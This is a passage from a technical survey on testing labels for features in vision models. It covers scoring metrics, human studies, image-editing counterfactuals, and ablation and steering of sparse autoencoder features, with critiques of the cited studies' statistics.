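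A simpler version of the task is to predict only whether the feature is active. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, gave a multimodal model the label and a set of new images, and used the F1 score to compare the model's answers with the activations. They validated this method on directions trained to detect known attributes of synthetic faces. Correct labels scored 88.2% and automatically generated ones 85.2%.

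The test sets contained equal numbers of active and inactive images, which makes broad labels look better than they are. Suppose a label fits every active image and 5% of the inactive ones. With 100 images of each kind, its F1 score is 0.98. If the feature is active on only one in 1,000 ordinary images, the label's F1 score on those images is 0.04. F1 passes the sanity checks, but it loses much of that advantage when the test set is balanced.

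Meissen and colleagues also found that the images that activate a feature most strongly can be a poor basis for its label. For example, a feature for weakly stained tissue may respond most to empty microscope slides. On tissue and satellite images, labels based on the most extreme activations scored about 6 points lower than labels based on a wider range.

### Scores that don't need a label

A low simulation score may mean that the label is wrong, or that the feature doesn't represent a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) address the second possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are to one another. They rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, embed the images with another vision model, DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity of every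 pair. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of the two images' rescaled activations.

In a test of the score, people compared the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score on 79.0% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

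The score does not evaluate the label, so the water feature would get the same score whether it was labelled "water" or "boat". The score also depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, so a feature that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and road crossings could score low even though it represents one concept.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score, their simulation score and five measures of an SAE's accuracy and structure across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. The two scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the five measures. They conclude that no single metric is enough to establish that SAE features are interpretable.

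The conclusion is reasonable, but the way they computed monosemanticity may explain part of the result. The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides the weighted sum by the number of image pairs, not by the total weight. Under that formula, a feature that is fully active on 1% of images and zero on the rest can't score above about 0.0001, because only one pair in 10,000 has any weight. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00, so they probably divided by the total weight. Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula, which gives lower scores to features that are seldom active. The averages for their three types of SAE fit this pattern:

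| SAE type | Share of features active at once | Monosemanticity score | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Fixed number of active features | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit (picks one feature at a time) | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The matching pursuit SAEs have the highest simulation scores and the lowest monosemanticity scores, though dividing by the total weight might change the monosemanticity ranking. The other two types are hardly sparse, with at least a fifth of their 12,288 features active at once, so their low simulation scores may not apply to SAEs in general.

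### What the statistical guarantees cover

Any of these scores can be too high or too low because of which images are in the probing set. Yan and colleagues call a label faithful if its true score, over all the images that the set represents, is high. They bound the error for a whole vocabulary at once, assuming the vocabulary is finite and the images are independent random draws.

If every word's score on the probing set is within r of its true score, the true score of the chosen label is at most 2r below that of the best available label. This is because the chosen label may have scored up to r too high and the best label up to r too low. For the AUC, r comes from the earlier formula for a single concept, with δ divided by the number of words. With 10,000 images, 20,000 words and δ = 0.05, r is 0.05 if every concept occurs in half of the images, so the chosen label is within about 0.10 of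 the best one. If every concept occurs in one image out of 1,000, r is 0.82 and the guarantee is useless, because 2r is 1.64 and two AUCs can't differ by more than 1.

The limit for accuracy is 0.03 however rare the concepts are, but accuracy fails both sanity checks. When a concept is rare, almost every image lacks it and leaves the feature inactive, which makes accuracy easy to estimate but also a poor measure of how well the label fits. IoU is a better compromise. It passes both checks, and its error was much smaller than the AUC's in simulations where one image in 1,000 contained the concept.

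A second guarantee, of stability, applies to the sets of possible labels that the researchers build by resampling the probing images. It puts a lower limit on the probability that such a set contains the right label. This limit rises with the number of images and with the right label's lead over the others. The guarantee assumes that the right label is in the vocabulary and that its true score is higher than every other label's by some fixed margin. Synonyms such as "blue" and "bleu" make that margin close to zero, and a polysemantic feature may have no single right label. The proof also treats the resamples as independent trials, although they all come from the same images and can share the same error.

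Yan and colleagues tried the method on ResNet-50 with 100 resamples. Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose candidates included "fostering" and "bibliographic". However, stable labels can still be inaccurate, since a small vocabulary can produce the same wrong label every time.

Both guarantees also take the concept vector as given. If CLIP marks every boat as water, more images will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

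### Which models have features that people understand

An older human test showed people the images that activate a unit most and least, then asked which of two new images would activate it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people could do this partly by elimination. When the strongest images were replaced with ones from the middle of the ranking, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The original test had rated ResNet-50 as more interpretable, with 83% against the transformer's 80%, but the transformer is ahead when accuracy is measured from these baselines.

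One study used two new tasks to compare SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that activates it. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis includes 13,400 responses from 377 people.

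ViT-S and ViT-B are transformers trained on labelled images, and ViT-B is the same size as the other four models. A location score of 50 is chance level. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between a description and the feature's image regions, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
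|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four newer models on location, plausibility and agreement. The choice of features may have helped it. Colin and colleagues selected those that mattered most for classifying ImageNet images, and a model trained with class labels may have more features that match nameable categories. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features were, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

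Six models are too few to support the title's claim that capability and interpretability are separate. None of the correlations with performance was statistically significant, but all six correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, so the results are compatible with a moderate trade-off. Features active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand, and this was the clearest pattern, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, also did better than DINOv2, but the two models differ in other ways.

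### What a perfect score would leave untested

Suppose "water" has a correlation of exactly 1 with the boat classifier's feature on a million photographs. If every photograph of water also shows ripples and no other photograph does, the concept vectors for "water" and "ripples" are identical, so every formula gives both labels the same score. Telling them apart requires an image that shows one without the other, which may mean generating or editing a picture.

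The score also doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the feature. The correlation would still be 1 if the final layer were retrained to ignore water. Oikarinen and colleagues evaluate only the link from image to activation, and note that explanations of a feature's effect on the output need a different kind of test.

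## Changing the image to test a label

An experimenter can separate two concepts that always occur together, such as water and ripples, by removing one from an image and keeping the other.

### The causal concept effect

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on every photograph with water and 0 on every other photograph. The probing set has 100 photographs, half of them with a boat:

| | With water | Without water | Mean activation |
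|---|---|---|---|
| With a boat | 45 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Without a boat | 5 | 45 | 0.1 |

Adding or removing a boat does not change the activation, although "boat" looks like a good label because the mean activation is 0.8 higher in photographs with a boat. Painting the boat out of a photograph leaves the water in place, and the activation stays at 1. Adding a boat to a street scene leaves the activation at 0. Half of the photographs show water, so the mean activation would be 0.5 whether all of them had a boat or none did.

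Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a model's output f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image and E is the average over images. The term do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into every image, rather than selecting the images that already contain it. The definition applies to a feature's activation as well as to a classifier's output. In the example, the observed difference for "boat" is 0.8, but its causal effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The causal effect of "water" is 1 − 0 = 1.

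Goyal and colleagues trained a network to classify images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In a biased version of the dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network still did not rely on colour. Switching a bar's colour while keeping its position and width left the prediction unchanged, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an older method that tests whether moving the activations towards a concept raises the score of a class, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused this score. Another possible reason is that TCAV measures how often the class score rises, not by how much, so even a negligible sensitivity to colour could produce a score of 1.0.

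The definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing any others. This is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, such as day and night. The effect is also an average, so it can be zero even if the feature responds to the concept. If adding a boat raises the activation by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average change is zero. The individual changes are therefore worth checking too.

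### Measuring the activation or the prediction

After editing the image, one can measure the feature's activation to test the label, or the model's prediction to test whether the model depends on the concept, through this feature or any other. Even if both change, the feature may not have contributed to the change in the prediction.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, measured how predictions changed when they altered a concept in existing photographs. They used segmentation models, which outline objects and surfaces, to find concepts such as grass, then repainted the outlined region in a different style. Repainting the grass lowered the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, by 25% on photographs of croquet balls but did not affect its accuracy on photographs of collies. If the repainting had simply damaged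 the photographs, accuracy should have fallen on the collies as well. The experiment shows that VGG16 uses grass to recognise croquet balls, but it doesn't identify the units involved.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured how editing an image changed both a driving model's SAE features and its planned path. The model plans the path from a camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. When they varied all three inputs, the motion and the instruction alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features, so they kept these two inputs fixed and edited only the image. In one example, turning a green traffic light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop.

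Images were edited in ways that should make a car stop, such as adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. The activations of the features that responded most to these edits were also raised directly, to see whether this made the car brake. In 61% of cases, the effect on braking was in the direction suggested by the feature's response to the edit, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between response and effect was 0.172, so the size of a feature's response to the edit explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. A feature's response to a red light is thus weak evidence that the model brakes because of that feature.

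### Removing the labelled object

If a unit's label is correct, removing the labelled concept from an image should lower the unit's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of LINE's labels this way for units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They took scene photographs that strongly activated a unit and used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the labelled concept. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the unit with that label.

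Other examples were less clear. For two units, the editing model failed to remove the object from some of the photographs. For another, most of the removals worked, but the activation rose in one photograph out of six. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that a person still has to inspect the edits. When they edited larger numbers of images, they also found that the edited image sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which could lower the activation by itself.

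These two faults bias the test in opposite directions. A correct label can look wrong if the object stays in the image, while a change of resolution can lower the activation and make a wrong label look right, whatever the editing model removed. The test also uses photographs that activate the unit exceptionally strongly, so almost any change is likely to lower the activation, which favours the label. The near-zero activations for the volcano and the steam train are good evidence for those two labels, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often LINE's labels are right.

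### Generating pictures of the label

It is also possible to generate new images of the labelled concept. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated images to reject bad labels. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Select.** Keep a unit only if its activation at the 99th percentile of the probing images is more than ten times its median activation. Other units are unlikely to have a clear preference.
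2. **Hypothesise.** Take the unit's 20 strongest images, crop each one to the most active region and group similar crops together. CLIP then picks two labels for each group, so a polysemantic unit can get labels for several meanings.
3. **Verify.** Generate images of each label and calculate the activation rate, which is the share of them that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probing images do.

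For one unit in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, although both labels came from images that strongly activated the unit.

On ResNet-50, the mean activation rate was 86.3% for the new procedure and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. This comparison isn't fair, because Ji and colleagues discard every label with a rate below the initial mean and then recalculate the mean from the rest. Suppose ten labels have rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Their mean is 55%, and dropping the five labels below it raises the mean to 80% without improving any label. Without this verification step, the procedure reached 72.9%, which is a better figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the procedure skips units with no clear preference.

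Co-occurrence is also a problem in generated pictures. Image generators learn from ordinary photographs, so most of their pictures of boats will include water. "Boat" could therefore get a high activation rate for a feature that responds only to water. Testing the feature with the prompt "a boat on a trailer in a driveway" would expose the mistake, but Ji and colleagues use only the label as the prompt. Goyal and colleagues also worried that the image generator they used to estimate causal effects might produce cars when they asked for bicycles.

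The test, like LINE, is limited by what the image generator can draw. The mean activation rate was 84.4% on a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes and 75.5% on one trained on satellite images. CLIP-Dissect's rate also fell, from 56.9% to 43.2%. Ji and colleagues point out that the generated images differed visibly from the real satellite images in perspective and texture.

### Experiments run by a language model

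In MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), introduced in 2024, a language model that also accepts images chooses the experiments. The language model writes short programs that retrieve the images that activate a unit most strongly, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's activation on them. For the boat classifier's feature, it might start with the hypothesis "boat", generate an image of a boat in a driveway, find that the feature is inactive, and then try an image of a lake without boats.

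MAIA's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. The original version used GPT-4 with vision. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o, MAIA failed to produce a description on the first run for about 10 units in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer. Three open models performed too poorly to use because they wrote programs that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts and accepted only one image at a time. Later systems do use open models, including OpenMAIA (2025) and a version of *AnyBottle* (2026) for models that run locally. That version asks for one to three prompts or edits at a time and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

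*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA into SAIA, a system that looks for the visual attributes a model relies on. Unlike MAIA, SAIA can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later ones. It also has tools for describing the active regions of images and summarising what a set of images has in common.

Running experiments doesn't guarantee better labels. In the crowdsourced comparison of labelling methods, MAIA did worse than CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments. An agent can rule out only the alternatives that its language model proposes, and its pictures have the same faults as other generated and edited pictures.

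### When the cause lies outside the active patch

To edit an image sensibly, one has to know which part causes the activation. In a vision transformer, this may not be the patch where the feature is active, because every attention layer mixes information between patches. In later layers, a patch of floor can carry information about an object across the room.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) introduced Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) to find the image patches responsible for a feature's activation. CaFE starts from the activation at one patch and works backwards through the SAE encoder and the transformer's layers. At each step it divides the activation among the numbers that contributed to it, until every patch of the original image has a score. The map of these scores is the feature's effective receptive field.

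One SAE feature in a CLIP model was most active on an empty patch of floor, but its effective receptive field centred on spilled pills. Han and colleagues call it the "despair" feature because it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A label based on a crop of the feature's most active patch would have described the floor.

The scores are only estimates of what caused the activation, so Han and colleagues checked them by changing images. They began with a blank image, inserted patches of the original in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the activation recovered. Across the layers, it recovered much faster than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. For features that were already active in the right place, the improvement was modest. They tried four ways of calculating the scores, and the best was AttnLRP, which is designed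 for attention layers.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Some features were active on patches away from the parts of the image that caused the activation. These were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14% of the features inspected (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 22%). Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective.

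The insertion test has its own weaknesses. Most of the image is blank at first, so the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The test also shows which patches matter, but not which of their properties. The "despair" feature might respond to the pills' shape, colour or scattered arrangement, and only a more specific edit could tell these apart.

### Features that respond to a missing concept

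Some features are more active when a concept is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can produce such a neuron by giving it a positive connection from one detector and a negative connection from another:

activation = ReLU(water − boat)

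If each detector's output is 1 or 0, this neuron is active on the open sea and inactive when a boat appears. The images that activate it most all show water without boats, so a labelling method that relies on them will produce the label "water" and miss the role of boats. Images with an activation of zero don't help either, because they include both boats at sea and ordinary streets. A boat on a trailer gives a value of −1, which stands out only before ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the image patches with the lowest values before ReLU.

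They tested whether these patches suppress neurons in three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel or neuron in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the mean activations.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
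| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches lowered the mean activation by 68% and 83%, compared with about 10% for random patches. This is strong evidence that something in the least activating patches suppresses the neurons. The result for the vision transformer is less clear. The least activating patches lowered the activation by 0.10, random patches lowered it by 0.04, and even the most activating patches lowered it slightly.

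The experiment doesn't identify the suppressing concept, but in the examples Hesse and colleagues inspected, it often came from a similar class. For instance, patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed one channel that helps ResNet-50 recognise Border collies. A NOT in a neuron's label isn't enough to show that the concept after it suppresses the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in concepts that an earlier labelling method had joined to a neuron's label with NOT, the mean activation in VGG19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

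Models can also use the absence of a spurious cue, as Hesse and colleagues showed with a classifier of skin lesions. In its training images, every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch. They trained the classifier with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. It then recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising this as well raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%.

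Adding a colourful patch still lowered the improved classifier's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%. Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that they had removed the bias is therefore too strong, although on images without patches the classifier was as accurate as one trained on unbiased data (81%).

### Edits that change more than the concept

The main objection to these tests is that an edit rarely changes only the intended concept. Removing a boat may also remove its passengers and reflection, and the editing model must fill the gap with new content. The result may look unlike any photograph in the network's training data. Gagvani and colleagues therefore name imperfect edits as a limitation of their driving study.

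The problem is worst when the model under test guides the edit. Many researchers look for counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes to an image that change a model's prediction. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, list three requirements: the prediction must change, the new image must stay close to the original, and it must look realistic. A search for the smallest change can meet the first two with an adversarial example, in which changes too small for a person to notice alter the prediction without altering any concept. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds that searching over all the pixels often changes properties that only correlate with the class. An editing model that follows a written instruction, as in LINE's test, gets no feedback from the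 model under test and so can't search for its weaknesses, though the edited images can still be unnatural.

The choice of replacement also affects the result. Santurkar and colleagues found that giving plants a floral style lowered accuracy on damselflies by 15% more than giving them a snowy style. The experiment measures the effect of replacing one thing with another, so reports of the result should name both. For concepts with more than two values, Goyal and colleagues give a version of their definition that compares two named values, such as grass and snow.

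Several controls can reduce these problems, and the most useful is a second edit of similar size to something unrelated. Suppose the water feature's activation falls from 0.90 to 0.15 when sand replaces the water, and from 0.90 to 0.80 when a new texture replaces an equal area of sky. The water then accounts for a fall of about 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. Hesse and colleagues' random patches serve the same purpose, because their visible edges are similar to those of the other patches. LINE's test has no such control, but the same editing model could be asked to remove an unrelated object. This would show how much of the fall comes from changes in resolution and other side effects.

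Software can also check the edit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses an object detector and a segmentation model to outline the region that should change. It accepts an edit only if enough pixels change inside the outline and few change outside it. The method aligns the two images before comparing them, so a slight shift of the whole picture doesn't count as a change. This test checks where the image changed but not whether the concept is gone. An edit that replaced a boat with a different boat would pass, so a person or another detector should look for the removed object in the new image.

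Masking copies only the outlined region of the edited image into the original, so everything outside the outline stays identical and the resolution doesn't change. The outline has to include the removed object's shadows and reflections, or the image may still contain evidence of the object. Copying can also leave a visible edge, so the control edit should have one too.

Finally, researchers can add the concept to images that lack it. In Hesse and colleagues' experiment, random patches lowered the mean activation in all three networks, while the most activating patches raised it in the two convolutional networks. If adding a pond to a photograph of a dry field strongly activates the feature, and adding a car park of the same size doesn't, damage to the image probably doesn't explain the activation.

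## Intervening inside the model

Painting the water out of a photograph can show that the boat classifier's feature responds to water, but not that the boat score depends on the feature. Testing that dependence requires changing the feature's activation while the model runs and keeping the photograph unchanged.

### Ablating and steering a feature

An SAE never reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly. If x is the activation vector and x̂ its reconstruction, the error is e = x − x̂, and

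x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c + e

Ablating feature k sets zₖ to zero and keeps every other term, including the error:

x′ = x − zₖdₖ

Steering sets the activation to a chosen value v instead:

x′ = x + (v − zₖ)dₖ

A simpler form of steering adds αdₖ regardless of the feature's current activation. In each case, the later layers run on x′, and the effect is the change in the model's output.

Suppose the boat score is 2.0 on the original activations x and 1.4 on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and the water feature contributes 0.5. If the later layers receive the reconstruction without the water feature, the score falls by 1.1 to 0.9, but 0.6 of that fall comes from replacing x with x̂. If the reconstruction error e is kept, the score falls by only 0.5, from 2.0 to 1.5. However, anything about water that the SAE failed to capture stays in e, so the model may still have some information about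 water after the ablation.

Ablation and steering can give opposite results for the same feature. Ablating an inactive feature subtracts nothing, but steering can still push the activations along its direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found an extreme case in a tiny artificial network whose true features are known. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on one axis. For five such pairs, ablating the matching SAE feature had no effect on one member, because the SAE feature never fired for it. Steering the same SAE feature still changed that member's output, and changed little else. Ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on a feature for the images being tested, while steering tests whether its output would change if the feature were stronger or weaker.

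### What to compare the effect with

Removing almost anything from a network's activations changes its output a little, so an ablation of feature k needs a control. Ablating features with about the same activation as feature k on the same images is a fairer control than ablating features chosen at random. Most SAE features are inactive on most images, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so any active feature would look important by comparison. Decoder directions have length 1, so ablating features with similar activations subtracts vectors of about the same size. Another possible control is to subtract a vector of length zₖ in a random direction.

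Large steps in random directions can also damage a model's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), they reduced the variety in a language model's vocabulary by about a third. It is therefore more useful to test whether the labelled feature does a different kind of damage. In the same study, suppressing three features at once filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 answers for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

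The effect of an intervention can also depend on its strength. One feature in the same study was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" after the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the model disclaimed being a person in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At the highest strength it never did. At half that strength it instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Testing only one strength would have missed the other effects. The study used language models, and nobody has shown that vision features switch in the same way, but trying several strengths takes little extra work. The range should include values that the feature takes on real images.

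It also helps to measure outputs that the feature shouldn't affect. If removing the water feature lowers the scores for "boat", "dog" and "piano" equally, the removal has impaired the classifier generally. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mainly criticizes researchers for seldom stating a hypothesis that their results could contradict. For the boat classifier, a suitable hypothesis would be that removing the water feature lowers the boat score on seaside photographs more than removing other features of equal size does, and leaves the piano score unchanged.

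### The dispute over class-selective units

Researchers argued about what ablation shows well before they applied SAEs to vision models. The argument concerned units that respond mainly to one class. A common measure of class selectivity is

selectivity = (μ_top − μ_rest) / (μ_top + μ_rest)

where μ_top is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean activation on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5.

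In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and found that selective units mattered no more to overall accuracy than the others. They concluded that focusing on a network's most selective units might be misleading. This complicates unit labeling, since selective units are the easiest to name.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and also measured accuracy for each class. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had been trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over the classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered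 accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain losses this large, even after picking the largest of 365 for each unit. Each class had 200 test images. If an ablation randomly flipped 5% of the answers between right and wrong, the net change for a class would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the largest loss would usually be around 5. The classes with large losses also tended to match what the units responded to, which random flips wouldn't produce.

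The disagreement was largely about which outcome to measure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but they also found that it does more damage to the class each unit affects most. Averaging over all classes hides this damage, especially when small gains in some classes offset the losses in others.

Redundancy can hide a unit's role even when accuracy is measured for a single class. Suppose two units detect water, each adds 1 to the boat score, and the classifier labels an image "boat" when the score exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit alone leaves a score of 1 and changes no labels, so single ablations would give each unit an importance of zero. Removing both leaves a score of 0, and the classifier misses every boat.

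Zhou, Sun and colleagues looked for groups of units that matter together by removing units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. Some of this gap is expected because the search selects the units that do the most damage, but the gap is still large. Another 2018 study, by Amjad and colleagues, also found that selective units were unimportant when removed singly but apparently useful when removed together.

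Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network has learned to work with them. They changed the training instead, by minimising

classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet by more than 2%. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when its mean selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. A further check showed that a shift of selectivity from single units to combinations of units was not the main explanation for these results.

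So networks can classify well with hardly any class-selective units. An ordinary network may still use the ones it has, and the bed unit suggests that it does. The result is also little evidence about labels such as "water", because class selectivity measures whether a unit picks out one class, which is a poor proxy for whether it represents one concept. In a classifier with ten classes, five always photographed on water and five never, a perfect water detector has a selectivity of only 0.38.

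### What replaces the removed activation

Setting an activation to zero may disrupt later layers as well as remove information. Suppose a unit's value stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every image. The value carries almost no information about what an image shows, but the later layers were trained with values near 5. Zeroing it could disrupt them badly, while replacing it with its mean would change almost nothing.

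*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports this problem in register tokens, which are extra lists of numbers that some vision transformers process along with the patches. Registers don't correspond to any part of the image. They hold information about the whole image that would otherwise be stored in the patches. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers after every layer in four ways. The table gives ImageNet classification accuracy and the segmentation overlap score, both in percent, for the small versions of two models.

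| Registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Mean over many images | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

DINOv3 works just as well with registers from a different image, so the zeroing result alone would overstate how much it relies on what its registers record about each image. For these tasks, the models need plausible values in the registers, but those values don't have to come from the input image. Zeroing four random patches lowered performance by at most 1 point, so the registers are unusually sensitive to zeros.

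Parodi and colleagues contrast this with the class token, where replacing the activations with their mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, the level of chance. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the classifier's only input is the class token, so it must give the same answer for every image once they all have the same token.

Zero is a more natural replacement for an SAE feature, because a feature that is active on 1% of images is zero on the other 99%. But some SAE features are active on half of all inputs. For those, zero may be as unusual as it is for a register, so repeating the test with the feature's mean or its value on another image would be a useful check.

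### Editing features in single patches

Stevens and colleagues ablate SAE features in vision transformers while keeping the reconstruction error. In their first experiment, a linear classifier on top of CLIP classifies 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. A user selects patches of an image, such as a blue jay's wing, and sees the features most active there, along with other images that activate those features. One feature appeared to represent blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed it, the classifier's prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

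Other edits gave similar results. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the model's prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing a feature for the Canada warbler's black necklace changed the prediction to Wilson's warbler, and removing the purple finch's red changed it to field sparrow.

These results are more informative than a drop in accuracy, because each new answer fits the label of the suppressed feature. But similar species are probably the classifier's second choices anyway, so damaging the model in other ways might have produced the same answers. Suppressing an unrelated feature of the same size on the blue jay would test this, but Stevens and colleagues don't report doing so. They found the examples by exploring the model in an interactive tool, and they don't report how often such interventions succeed.

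A second experiment used DINOv2 and a linear layer that assigns each patch one of 151 classes. Suppressing a "sand" feature in every patch changed the predictions for the sand to "earth, ground" and "water", and left those for the rest of the picture almost unchanged. Stevens and colleagues take this as evidence that the features work independently of one another. But the method partly explains why the other predictions barely changed. If the feature is inactive on a patch of sky, setting it to zero there changes nothing, and the prediction for that patch can change only through attention between patches in the one remaining layer. Edits can also help correct labels. Suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van from the predictions, so the label "car" is probably too narrow.

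### Removing the top ten concepts from a CLIP prediction

In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the ablation covers a large set of images and has a random control. The method, EZPC, learns a direction aⱼ for each of 4,751 concepts, starting from CLIP's text vectors for their names. For an image vector v and the text vector t of a class, it writes the class score as a sum with one term per concept:

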